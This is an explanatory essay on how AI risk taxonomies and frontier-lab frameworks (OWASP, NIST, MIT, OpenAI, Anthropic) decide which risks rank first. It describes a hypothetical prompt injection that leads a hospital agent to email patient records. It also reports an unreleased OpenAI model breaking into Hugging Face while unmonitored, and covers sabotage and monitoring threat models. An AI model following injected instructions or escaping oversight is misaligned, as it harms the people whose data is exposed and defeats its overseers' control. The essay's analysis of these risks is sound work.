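# How AI risk taxonomies decide what counts as the top risk

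## What a ranking of AI risks is and who publishes one

A ranking of AI risks is anything that puts some of the harms AI might cause ahead of others, so that people with limited money and staff know where to begin. Security bodies, governments, AI companies and academics all publish them, and in 2026 they disagree about what comes first. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit that writes security guidance for software developers, ranks prompt injection first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Prompt injection is input that makes a language model act against its developer's intentions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. The top risk was dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities such as deception,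 weapons design or hacking that raise an AI system's potential to cause mass harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, covers only four threat models in its risk report, all of them catastrophic.

These publishers ranked different kinds of things for different readers, and much of their disagreement probably comes from this rather than from different views of the facts. A taxonomy sorts risks into named categories but does not by itself rank them. A threat model is narrower than a category. It describes a path from an AI system, through an actor or a failure, to a specific harm. For example, one of many threat models in the category "biological weapons" is that a chatbot guides a novice through culturing a dangerous virus, the novice releases it, and people die.

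The usual argument for ranking risks is that organizations have limited resources to address them. Saeri and colleagues cite the risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute, which calls for triage for this reason and because risks vary in severity. They also cite ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, which recommends ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood, then allocating effort in proportion to expected harm.

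That recipe uses two criteria. Likelihood is the chance that a harm occurs within a stated period. Severity is how bad the harm would be, in deaths, money or another stated measure. People who rank AI risks often add two more. Permanence is how long a harm lasts and how hard it is to undo, and tractability is how much of the risk a given amount of effort would remove.

A family that lives near a fault line and keeps all its photographs on one ageing hard drive faces two risks. The drive will quite likely fail within ten years. The severity is low, at least in money, since a new drive is cheap and nobody gets hurt, but the loss is permanent because nobody can retake the photographs. The risk is also very tractable, since copying the files takes an evening. A major earthquake in the same ten years is much less likely and far more severe. Builders can repair most of the damage, but the deaths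 are permanent. The family can bolt its shelves to the wall but cannot prevent the earthquake. The hard drive ranks first by likelihood and the earthquake ranks first by severity. If the family has one free evening, it should perhaps copy the photographs, even if it fears the earthquake more.

### Four forms a list can take

The simplest form of ranking is an ordered list. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP's top ten places sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency (roughly, giving an AI system more power to act than it needs) third. An ordered list is easy to use, but it doesn't show how far apart its entries are, or whether they differ at all. In the expert panel, the top two risks were dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics (the pressure on developers and states to race one another), and both averaged 3.49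 on a five-point severity scale.

A tiered list avoids that false precision by grouping risks into bands without ranking the risks within each band. The European Union's AI Act works this way, with different duties for different levels of risk. So does the scale in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, which grades reported AI incidents from negligible to catastrophic in each of 13 categories of harm. But a tiered list can leave out harms that don't fit the unit it grades. The MIT scale grades single incidents, so it misses harms that build up over many events, such as the displacement of workers.

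Other lists, such as the one in Anthropic's report, depend on an entry test, a set of conditions a risk must meet to be included. The important decision is whether a risk passes this test, and it is made before anyone compares entries. The biggest difference in treatment is between a risk that barely passes and one that narrowly fails.

Finally, an unordered list names some risks without indicating which matters most, but it still ranks them above those it leaves out. A company that works through such a list will give every item some attention, perhaps an owner and a test, and may give unlisted risks none. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026), which argues for putting human rights at the centre of the debate, makes the general point that what passes for objective risk results from people's choices about what to name, measure and address.

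Two government documents on AI risk can give readers quite different priorities without ranking any risk above another, because each leaves out risks that the other includes. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a discussion paper on the risks of frontier AI in 2023, and NIST published a list of risks for generative AI in 2024. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, checked both against one set of 24 categories. They found eight in the British paper and ten in the American one, with only three in both: unfair discrimination, large-scale disinformation and surveillance, and the use of AI for cyberattacks or weapons. Privacy and environmental harm appear only in the American document, while dangerous capabilities and AI systems that pursue their own goals against human wishes appear only in the British one.

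In practice, rankings mix these forms. OWASP's list is ordered and also has a cut-off, since it leaves out every risk after the tenth. A list with an entry test may or may not rank the risks that pass it.

### Who publishes the lists, and for what

Most rankings that affect engineers or regulators come from three kinds of publisher, each with a different purpose for its list.

Industry and security bodies write for people who build and defend software. OWASP publishes its top ten to help developers, data scientists and security professionals decide what to work on, according to Infosecurity Magazine. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, produced something similar for chatbots. Its staff sorted the risks behind 135 real incidents and linked those risks to mitigations, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). Lists of this sort lean towards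 problems that a development team can address, rather than problems like the concentration of economic power, which may be grave but can't be fixed in a software release.

Governments use lists of risks to decide what to discuss, what to recommend and what to require. The 2023 British paper was background reading for that year's AI Safety Summit. NIST's guidance is voluntary. The EU's AI Act is binding, so placing a risk in one of its levels has legal consequences.

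AI companies use risk lists mainly to run their own safety work. Developers of the most capable models often do this by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. The framework that Shanghai AI Lab wrote with the consultancy Concordia AI, for example, first identifies risks in four categories (misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic risks), then sets thresholds only for the risks it has identified. Analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance follow.

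Slattery and colleagues say that some plans, such as those from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, may address relatively few risks. That criticism is fair if readers treat such a plan as a full list of AI risks. It is weaker if the plan is meant to determine when a model needs stronger safeguards, because a trigger that covered every possible harm would be hard to operate. A publisher's purpose can also matter more than the type of organization it is. Slattery and colleagues code a 2025 list from IBM, which sells AI software to businesses, as covering 16 of the 24 risk categories. They code *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a 2023 paper whose first author worked at Google DeepMind, as covering two categories, both missing from IBM's list. One is dangerous capabilities, and the other is cyberattacks and weapons.

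University researchers don't belong to any of the three families, but they supply all of them with categories and evidence. Both the expert panel and the largest attempt to collect everyone's lists in one place are academic work.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

A team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the AI Risk Repository, a public database, by collecting other people's taxonomies. It began in August 2024 with about 770 categories of risk from 43 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, and its fourth version came out in December 2025. It now holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents, in seven domains and 24 subdomains. The comparisons above use those 24 subdomains as their categories, and the expert panel rated them too.

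In April 2024, Slattery and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers. This search, citation searches and early suggestions from experts produced 17,288 distinct records. The reviewers screened them using software that learns from their decisions and moves the records most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. They stopped after 7,945 records, when the software was no longer turning up anything relevant. They then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts have since proposed another 122 documents, and the team accepted 31.

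To qualify, a document had to propose its own broad classification of AI risks. The team excluded papers that covered only one category of risk or one industry, and documents not in English. It copied every risk from each document, keeping the original wording where possible, and then coded each one. To create the 24 subdomains, it started with a taxonomy of language model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind and revised it where the risks did not fit. The team classified 87% of the 1,725 entries. The rest lacked detail or did not describe a risk.

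A typical document covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and the range is one to 20. The table lists the five subdomains that the most documents mention, the four that the fewest mention, and two others that fewer documents mention than the top five but that the expert panel ranked highly. The figures come from Slattery and colleagues.

| Subdomain | Share of documents that mention it | Share of all recorded risks |
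|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 5% |
| Compromise of privacy | 56% | 5% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 8% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 51% | 6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 26% | 5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 1% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 16% | 1% |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 16% | 1% |
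| Multi-agent risks (from AI systems interacting) | 7% | 3% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | under 1% |

The middle column counts how many authors included each topic. Discrimination has the highest count and the welfare of AI systems the lowest, but this does not make the column a ranking of risks, because authors include topics for reasons that have little to do with how much harm to expect.

The 74 documents are not independent. Weidinger is first author on three of them, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, and each counts separately. Later authors also read earlier documents and reuse their headings. Fifty-nine of the documents are journal articles, preprints or conference papers, so the count mostly reflects what academics write about. It also puts new topics at a disadvantage, however important they are. For example, few taxonomies could have included multi-agent risks before developers began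 deploying AI agents in large numbers.

The result also depends on what one counts. Discrimination appears in 63% of documents and exposure to toxic content in 33%. By individual entries, however, toxic content is ahead, with 8% of the database against 6%, because the documents that cover it tend to divide it into more categories. Multi-agent risks make up 3% of all entries, although only five documents mention them.

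Laws and policies show a similar pattern. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also finds that security, privacy and transparency are among the subdomains that governance documents cover better, while power centralization, multi-agent risks and AI welfare are among those they cover less. It suggests that coverage may depend on how mature a topic is in policy debate, whether technical or legal tools for it already exist, or how neatly it fits concepts that regulators already use. All of these would favour a familiar risk over a new one of the same size.

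The expert panel rated the severity of the same 24 subdomains. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics tied for first with the panel but come 19th and 20th by number of documents. The two rankings are closer on cyberattacks and weapons, which came third with the panel and are second by number of documents. Frequency of mention doesn't measure severity, and Slattery and colleagues don't claim that it does. They write that the Repository could not capture how likely or how severe its risks are, and they ask for research that would. Several of them later ran the expert panel.

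## Choosing what kind of thing to rank

Anyone scoring AI risks first has to decide what kind of thing to list, such as flaws in an application, abilities of a model, uses of a system, or harms to people. Each choice suits some readers, and the same event can rank near the top of one list and be missing from another.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, a model that can take actions, to answer patients' messages. This agent can open files and send email. An attacker posing as a patient sends it a message containing hidden instructions. The agent follows them and emails the attacker the medical records of 4,000 people.

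On a list of application flaws, this incident is prompt injection. It is also excessive agency, because an agent that answers messages doesn't need the ability to open every file and write to strangers, and the result is sensitive information disclosure. All three flaws are on OWASP's list of ten (OWASP has a separate list for agents), and the leak could count towards any of them. Such a list helps the hospital's developers because each entry points to a repair, such as removing the agent's ability to email outsiders.

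The leak might not appear on a list of model abilities. AI companies use these lists to set capability thresholds, so they grade the worst things a model could help someone do, and sending an email isn't one of them. The leak would appear only if the attacker had planned it with help from a second, more capable model, and the entry would then be that model's skill at hacking.

The entry on a list of uses would be something like "answering patients, with access to their records", and it would rank high before anything went wrong. The EU's AI Act ranks uses, and so does the OCC (2026), a US bank regulator, which gives its examiners illustrative risk tiers for banks' use of AI in work such as credit decisions, payments and customer service. Uses are convenient for regulators to rank because they can often see what a system is for without inspecting the model, but the hospital couldn't tell from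 the entry what to repair.

On a list of harms, the leak is a loss of privacy, as are leaks that involve no attacker, such as a model repeating records from its training data. The leak might also come under blackmail if the attacker demanded money, or under discrimination if an employer saw a diagnosis. This is the list the patients would care about most, although it gives the developers the least help.

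A taxonomy can also classify attacks. A draft that NIST (2026) published in November sorts attacks on AI systems by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The draft calls AI "super intelligence". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that a White House order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to switch to that term but left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The new term doesn't mean that NIST has moved to a different class of system.

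The best unit is probably the one that the list's readers can act on. Mixing units causes problems. If "prompt injection" and "loss of privacy" are both entries, the list ranks a cause against its own effect, and the hospital leak could count as evidence for either.

### How splitting a category changes the order

Even with one unit throughout, somebody has to decide how broad each category is. Suppose an organization sorts 100 reports of AI incidents into misuse (40), malfunction (35) and bias (25), so misuse ranks first. If it then decides that misuse is too vague and splits the same 40 reports into cyberattack (15), fraud (15) and weapons (10), malfunction ranks first.

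More regrouping can put any of the three first. The table shows four ways to sort the same 100 reports. In the third, the organization also splits malfunction into wrong answers (20) and breakdowns (15). In the fourth, it keeps misuse as one category and counts bias as a kind of malfunction.

| Grouping | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three categories | Misuse, 40 | Malfunction, 35 | Bias, 25 |
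| Misuse split | Malfunction, 35 | Bias, 25 | Cyberattack and fraud, 15 each |
| Misuse and malfunction split | Bias, 25 | Wrong answers, 20 | Breakdowns, cyberattack and fraud, 15 each |
| Bias merged into malfunction | Malfunction, 60 | Misuse, 40 | None |

This can happen unintentionally. A team of security specialists will probably divide cyberattacks into several narrow categories and put everything it knows less about under one heading. Ranking by counts then pushes the team's own subject down the list.

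In a ranking by average severity, splitting a category can have the opposite effect. Suppose raters use a scale from one to five, and give each of the 10 weapons reports a five and each of the other 30 misuse reports a two. Misuse then averages 2.75, and ranks below malfunction if malfunction averages three. If weapons has its own entry, it tops the list with an average of five, because the milder cases of fraud and hacking no longer lower its score. An advocate who wants attention for a rare and terrible risk is therefore helped by a narrow category if the list ranks by severity, and by a broad one if it ranks by frequency.

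No level of detail is right for every purpose, but the publisher can at least set the categories before counting and print the total for each broad heading next to the figures for its parts. Readers can then see that misuse still accounts for 40 of the 100 reports even when malfunction ranks first.

### NIST's framework and its list of twelve risks

NIST has published two documents on AI risk that use different units of analysis. The first, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is voluntary guidance for organizations that build or use AI. It deals with one AI system at a time, in a particular setting. The organization ranks that system's risks itself and should give the most urgent attention to those it judges highest.

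NIST has no ranked list, but it does give some hints about priority. It wants the most urgent attention for safety risks that could cause serious injury or death. It also suggests that systems trained on sensitive data, or whose outputs affect people, may deserve a higher starting priority than systems that deal only with other computers. If severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, NIST says an organization should stop development and deployment until it can manage them. The hospital's agent would start fairly high under this guidance.

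The second document does contain a list. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), subtitled *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, applies the framework to systems that generate text, images and other content. It sets out twelve risks, numbered from one to twelve:

1. information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons
2. confabulation (confidently stated false content)
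3. dangerous, violent or hateful content
4. data privacy
5. environmental impacts
6. harmful bias or homogenization
7. human-AI configuration (for example, people relying too much on a system)
8. information integrity
9. information security
10. intellectual property
11. obscene, degrading or abusive content
12. value chain and component integration (problems with parts and data from suppliers)

NIST numbered its list of risks in alphabetical order, so weapons come first because they are filed under "CBRN". In July 2024, NIST wrote that, according to recent research, language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered. That is a poor guide to the models of 2026, but it shows that first place on the list didn't reflect a judgement about the size of the risk.

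NIST's alphabetical list of risks is easy to misread as a ranking. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a law firm's summary for clients, describes a selection of the entries as "among the most significant risks identified by NIST". The selection starts with CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons and confabulation, the first two entries in NIST's alphabetical order.

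The profile also lists different kinds of things. NIST says it labelled each risk by its outcome, its object or its source. Confabulation is something a model does, intellectual property is something people may damage, and the value chain is where problems begin. The hospital leak therefore fits two entries, data privacy for the exposure of health data and information security for the attack that caused it.

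NIST asked readers of the April 2024 draft whether it should sort the twelve risks further. The final version offers one possible grouping in a footnote, derived partly from the interim edition of what is now the International AI Safety Report. It lists five risks under technical failure, six under misuse and three under harm to society at large. The total is fourteen rather than twelve because data privacy appears in all three groups. The footnote counts harmful bias as a technical failure. Combining bias with malfunction in the same way gave malfunction 60 reports out of 100 in the last row of the table.

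NIST's profile covers only risks for which there was already evidence in mid-2024, and excludes speculative ones that might arise in more advanced systems. This probably explains why AI systems that pursue their own goals appear in the British government's 2023 paper but not in NIST's. NIST didn't apply the rule strictly, though. Its entry on weapons is largely about what AI may do "in the future", and NIST concedes that existing tools could not yet do some of it.

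NIST is willing to prioritize actions that organizations can take. According to Inside Privacy, NIST's draft profile on cybersecurity and AI gives recommended security outcomes a priority of one, two or three. This ranks defensive work without requiring NIST to decide whether bias is worse than fraud.

### Scope changes in the United States and Britain

In July 2025 the White House told NIST to revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The quotation is from the copy of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents.

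The government's reason is free speech. The plan says federal policy must not interfere with free expression, and AI bought by the government should reflect truth and not "social engineering agendas". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said AI systems must reflect "truth and objectivity, not top down ideological bias" (Nextgov, *White House unveils AI action plan targeting regulation and ‘ideological bias’*, 2025). The government seems to worry that listing misinformation as a risk in a federal document encourages developers to decide for their users what is true.

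One objection is that some of what the order targets isn't in the framework. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation. The 2024 profile does, under information integrity, but the plan names only the framework. The framework's passage on diversity is an instruction to involve a diverse team in decisions about risk, so deleting it would change who ranks the risks without removing any from a list. The framework's closest instruction on climate is to assess the environmental impact of training and managing models. The order would have a larger effect if NIST also applied it to the profile, where information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias are three of the twelve entries.

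Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America’s AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025) says that the United States has little red tape to remove compared with Europe. That is especially true here, since the framework is voluntary and removing a topic relieves no company of a duty. But a company using the revised version may not think to test for the harm, which will be as likely and as severe as before.

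NIST has been slow to revise the framework. In a briefing on 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the revised version as future work, and on 24 August a notice on its website still described a new version as in progress. In April, NIST also released a concept note for guidance on AI in critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

Its testing work gives a better idea of current priorities. The March briefing describes tests of what models can do in the cyber, chemical and biological domains. To study agent hijacking, which is close to the hospital's problem, NIST staff built a mock office suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files and measured how easily an attacker could take over an agent working there.

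NIST also still studies misleading content, but the White House has chosen which kinds. The same action plan calls for NIST to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, and the briefing lists a report on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, under this heading. Another project will help forensic examiners detect deepfakes in court evidence.

The British government made a similar choice in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, argued that the change would protect citizens from people who would turn AI against them, and tied it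 to the government's plans for economic growth. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the narrower remit could leave a range of harms to people and society unaddressed.

A specialist body can reasonably focus on doing a few things well, and the British decision to stop testing for bias does little harm if another body with similar skills and access to models takes over that work. If none does, government testing will no longer cover bias, even though no one has compared it with the risks that are still tested.

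### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also narrowed its scope before assessing risks. It covers only what it calls emerging risks of general-purpose AI, meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. NIST's 2024 profile did nearly the opposite, covering risks supported by evidence and excluding those from more advanced systems. Loss of control over AI systems has its own section in the international report but no entry in NIST's profile.

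The report discusses eight risks in three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The 2025 edition had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, and the 2026 edition has none of these. One stated reason for the narrower scope is to complement other efforts, including a United Nations scientific panel on AI. That reason concerns how to divide the work, so dropping the sections doesn't show that the experts found those risks to be small.

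The report also does not rank the eight risks it keeps. It reviews the evidence on each and makes no policy recommendations. A reader who cites it to show that cyberattacks matter more than job losses, for example, is adding a judgement the experts did not make.

### Checks for this step

A reader should first check whether the categories are similarly broad. In NIST's profile, information security ranges from phishing to the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), while confabulation is a single behaviour. A reader can test whether this affects a ranking by splitting the leading category into its two or three obvious parts, merging the narrowest categories with their neighbours, and ranking again. If the leader changes, its place depended on how the categories were divided and should not be used to set a budget.

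To find overlap, two people can each sort the same twenty real incidents into the categories without conferring. Incidents that they file differently, or that either wants to file twice, show where the categories overlap. Overlap does little harm in an unordered list if a team works through every entry. In a ranking, it may give one risk two places, or split that risk's support between two entries and make it look smaller than it is. In the expert panel's list, for example, weapons and hacking fall under two of the categories.

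It also helps to know who decided what was out of scope, when, and why. New evidence can bring back a risk that a standards body left out for lack of evidence, but it may not bring back one that a government removed for political reasons, so someone using the government's list will need another source for that topic. Some publishers don't state their exclusions, so readers can't tell whether a missing risk scored low or was never scored.

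## Setting a test that a risk must pass to be listed

Once the categories are settled, one way to decide which risks get serious attention is to score every risk and sort by the result, as the expert panel did with severity. AI companies mostly use an entry test instead. They apply special evaluations and safeguards to the risks that pass, and handle the rest under their ordinary policies.

Ranking risks by total score and setting an entry test can give different results. Suppose a company scores Risk A five out of five on four conditions and one on the fifth, and scores Risk B three on all five. Risk A totals 21 points and Risk B totals 15, so a ranking by total puts A first. An entry test that requires at least three points on every condition includes B and excludes A. Under the test, a high score on one condition can't make up for a low score on another, so whoever picks the conditions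 largely decides the list. Adding more conditions can only shorten the list or leave it unchanged.

Companies have reasons to want a short list. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that extra work on a few risks produces sturdier safeguards than thin coverage of many, and that some of those safeguards will help with other risks too. Safeguards also use computing power. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring that the company now requires for its most capable models uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

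### OpenAI's five conditions

The clearest example of an entry test is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a document that OpenAI (2023) first issued in December 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses it to decide which models are too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. The framework lists model abilities, and those that pass the test become "tracked categories". OpenAI checks each major new model for them and prepares safeguards in advance. To be tracked, an ability must create a risk that meets five conditions:

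- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible threat model ends in severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021. An old kind of harm can count as new if AI changes its scale, its cost or who can cause it.
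- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

None of OpenAI's five criteria concerns how likely the harm is. A plausible risk needs a causal pathway, but that pathway can be very unlikely. OpenAI considers likelihood later, when it judges whether its safeguards are good enough for a particular release, whereas the ISO method weights impact by likelihood from the start. OpenAI's order is probably sensible for disasters that have never happened, because there is no record for estimating their frequency.

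The fixed 2021 baseline in the "net new" condition prevents a danger from dropping off the list simply because several companies have released models that pose it. That could happen if OpenAI compared each model with whatever was already on the market. Competition can still weaken the safeguards. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but it must first confirm the facts and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

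The last condition contains an "or", so a sudden disaster meets it even if people can repair the damage afterwards. The condition excludes only harms that build up gradually and that people could still stop or undo.

OpenAI says in a footnote that Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly informed its criteria. Meta published the framework in February 2025, two months before OpenAI's revision, and set four conditions for a risk: it had to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI kept the wording of the last two almost unchanged, including the 2021 date. It made "measurable" a separate condition, although Meta had already asked for threat scenarios that testers could simulate. Meta's list of dangers was shorter than OpenAI's, covering only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons.

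People still have to apply the conditions, in a process OpenAI calls holistic. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the threat models and makes recommendations. The company's leaders can accept or reject these, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Outsiders can compare a decision with the published conditions but have no part in making it.

### How four dangers fared

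Biological weapons pass the test easily. In OpenAI's threat model, a person with basic technical training uses a model to create a known biological or chemical threat, with help that the tools of 2021 could not have given. This meets the requirements for a pathway and for something new. Specialists have written tests for five stages of the process, from the idea to the release, so OpenAI can measure a model's ability to help. OpenAI thinks that, at the extreme, a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones could kill millions of people, and that society would have few defences. Chemical weapons are in the same category, but OpenAI expects biological weapons to be more severe, so it prioritises the biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category.

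The 2025 revision promoted AI self-improvement, the ability of an AI system to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. It had been part of a broader category, model autonomy, which OpenAI split into three. OpenAI decided that self-improvement qualified by itself because AI abilities might accelerate quickly and in ways that are hard to track, causing unpredictable and perhaps irreversible harm. Long-range autonomy (acting for a long time without human direction) and autonomous replication (surviving and spreading without help) did not qualify because OpenAI judged that their threat models were not yet mature enough. All three would have passed or failed together if OpenAI had kept model autonomy whole, so splitting a category can change the result of an entry test, just as it can change a ranking by counts.

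Self-improvement meets the "severe" condition only indirectly. Faster research doesn't itself kill anyone, but OpenAI is concerned that new abilities and risks would appear faster than its staff could find and control them.

Nuclear and radiological weapons lost their tracked status, although few harms are more severe. OpenAI notes that basic information about nuclear weapons design is public, but the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified. A builder would also need fissile material and specialized equipment. OpenAI concludes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so the risk mainly fails the condition that it be measurable. The physical obstacles may also make the risk less plausible, though OpenAI doesn't put it in those terms. The company moved both kinds of weapon to a "research category" for dangers that don't meet the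 five conditions but might still cause or contribute to severe harm. It still builds safeguards against requests for help with such weapons and tests whether its models refuse them.

Persuasion was a tracked category in 2023, but the updated framework doesn't list it even as a research category. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI now handles it through its Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave), limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. In the framework itself, OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria, which concern a specific definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems it causes need society-wide solutions. OpenAI cites its work on standards and state laws for showing where AI-generated content came from as examples of such solutions.

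### The argument over persuasion

The case against removing persuasion is that a sufficiently persuasive model could cause severe harm by OpenAI's definition. The pathway to such harm is easy to describe. If a political movement used the model to turn a population against vaccination during an epidemic, thousands of people could die. Propaganda is old, but a model that could talk privately with each of ten million people would change its scale and cost, and the "net new" condition allows for both changes.

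OpenAI could reasonably reply that these deaths would depend on the choices of millions of people, so no test of a model could closely track them, and that a society would have months or years to respond. Those points might justify taking persuasion off the tracked list, but they don't explain why it isn't a research category, since everything in the research categories fails the five conditions too. To leave persuasion out of both groups, OpenAI must think either that it couldn't even contribute to severe harm or that the framework is the wrong tool for it.

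OpenAI's remark about societal solutions suggests the second explanation. But none of the five conditions concerns who is best placed to act, and OpenAI still tracks biology even though its planned responses to the most dangerous level of biological ability include work on public policy and pandemic preparedness. A better argument might be that a filter can recognize a request for help with a pathogen more easily than it can tell propaganda from ordinary advocacy. If so, a rule that blocks release until safeguards work could block a persuasive model forever, or allow its release with safeguards that do little.

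Test results in a tracked category can hold up a release, but persuasion test results no longer can under the framework, because persuasion was removed from the tracked categories in April 2025. This is a drawback because usage rules and investigations mostly deal with products that people already have.

Google DeepMind made the opposite choice five months later, in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous abilities much as OpenAI's does. The new threshold covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. Defining the risk this way makes it easier to measure, because researchers can test whether conversations with a model change volunteers' beliefs. They may not be able to test whether those changes would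 lead to thousands of deaths, so they have to use judgment for that step. OpenAI leaves harmful manipulation out of its comparable framework but includes it as a risk area in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about legal compliance.

Companies agree more about other dangers. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the published safety policies of twelve companies. Most cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and several also cover automated AI research. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the companies read one another's policies. OpenAI acknowledges Meta's influence and notes that some of its own reporting procedures parallel Anthropic's. Because the policies share dangers and wording, they are not separate judgements about what is most dangerous, and neither are the taxonomies in the MIT repository.

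### OpenAI's promised revision

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets two thresholds for each category of risk it tracks. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it opens a new kind of route to severe harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development, and must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical threshold.

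On 7 August 2026, before the promised update had appeared, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was developing, might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity. On 18 August the company announced that it would "evolve" the framework because it needed to go beyond its current approach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, connects the decision to an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

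Cybersecurity was already a tracked category, so neither event shows that the entry test had missed a danger. The problem arose at a later step. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what it could do. A correct list of dangers gives little protection if the safeguards rely on underestimates of a model's abilities.

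OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still uses the same three tracked categories to structure its safety tests of two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the results quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biological and chemical abilities. Astra is also OpenAI's first public release to meet the High threshold for self-improvement, the category that OpenAI had promoted 19 months earlier. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

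The following day, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers containing and monitoring models during research, internal use and public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all activity by its most capable research models. If one of them reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work.

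Safeguards like these make the entry test matter less. A monitor can catch unauthorized access whether or not anyone has listed the danger behind it, so some unlisted risks are now covered too. These safeguards help much less against persuasion, because a model can persuade someone within the conversation it is supposed to be having.

### Anthropic's criteria

Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling catastrophic risk. It was the first report of its kind, apart from a pilot that covered a single threat model. The report assesses Anthropic's activities as a whole, including its safeguards and the models that only its staff use, whereas the company's system cards concentrate on what each new model can do. Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months.

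The report covers four threat models:

- High-stakes sabotage: a model working inside a powerful organization tampers with its systems or decisions.
- Automated research and development: AI speeds up technical fields so much that it upsets the balance of power, or helps AI systems with dangerous goals.
- Known chemical and biological weapons: AI helps individuals or small groups with limited resources to obtain them.
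- Novel chemical and biological weapons: AI helps better-resourced groups to create weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

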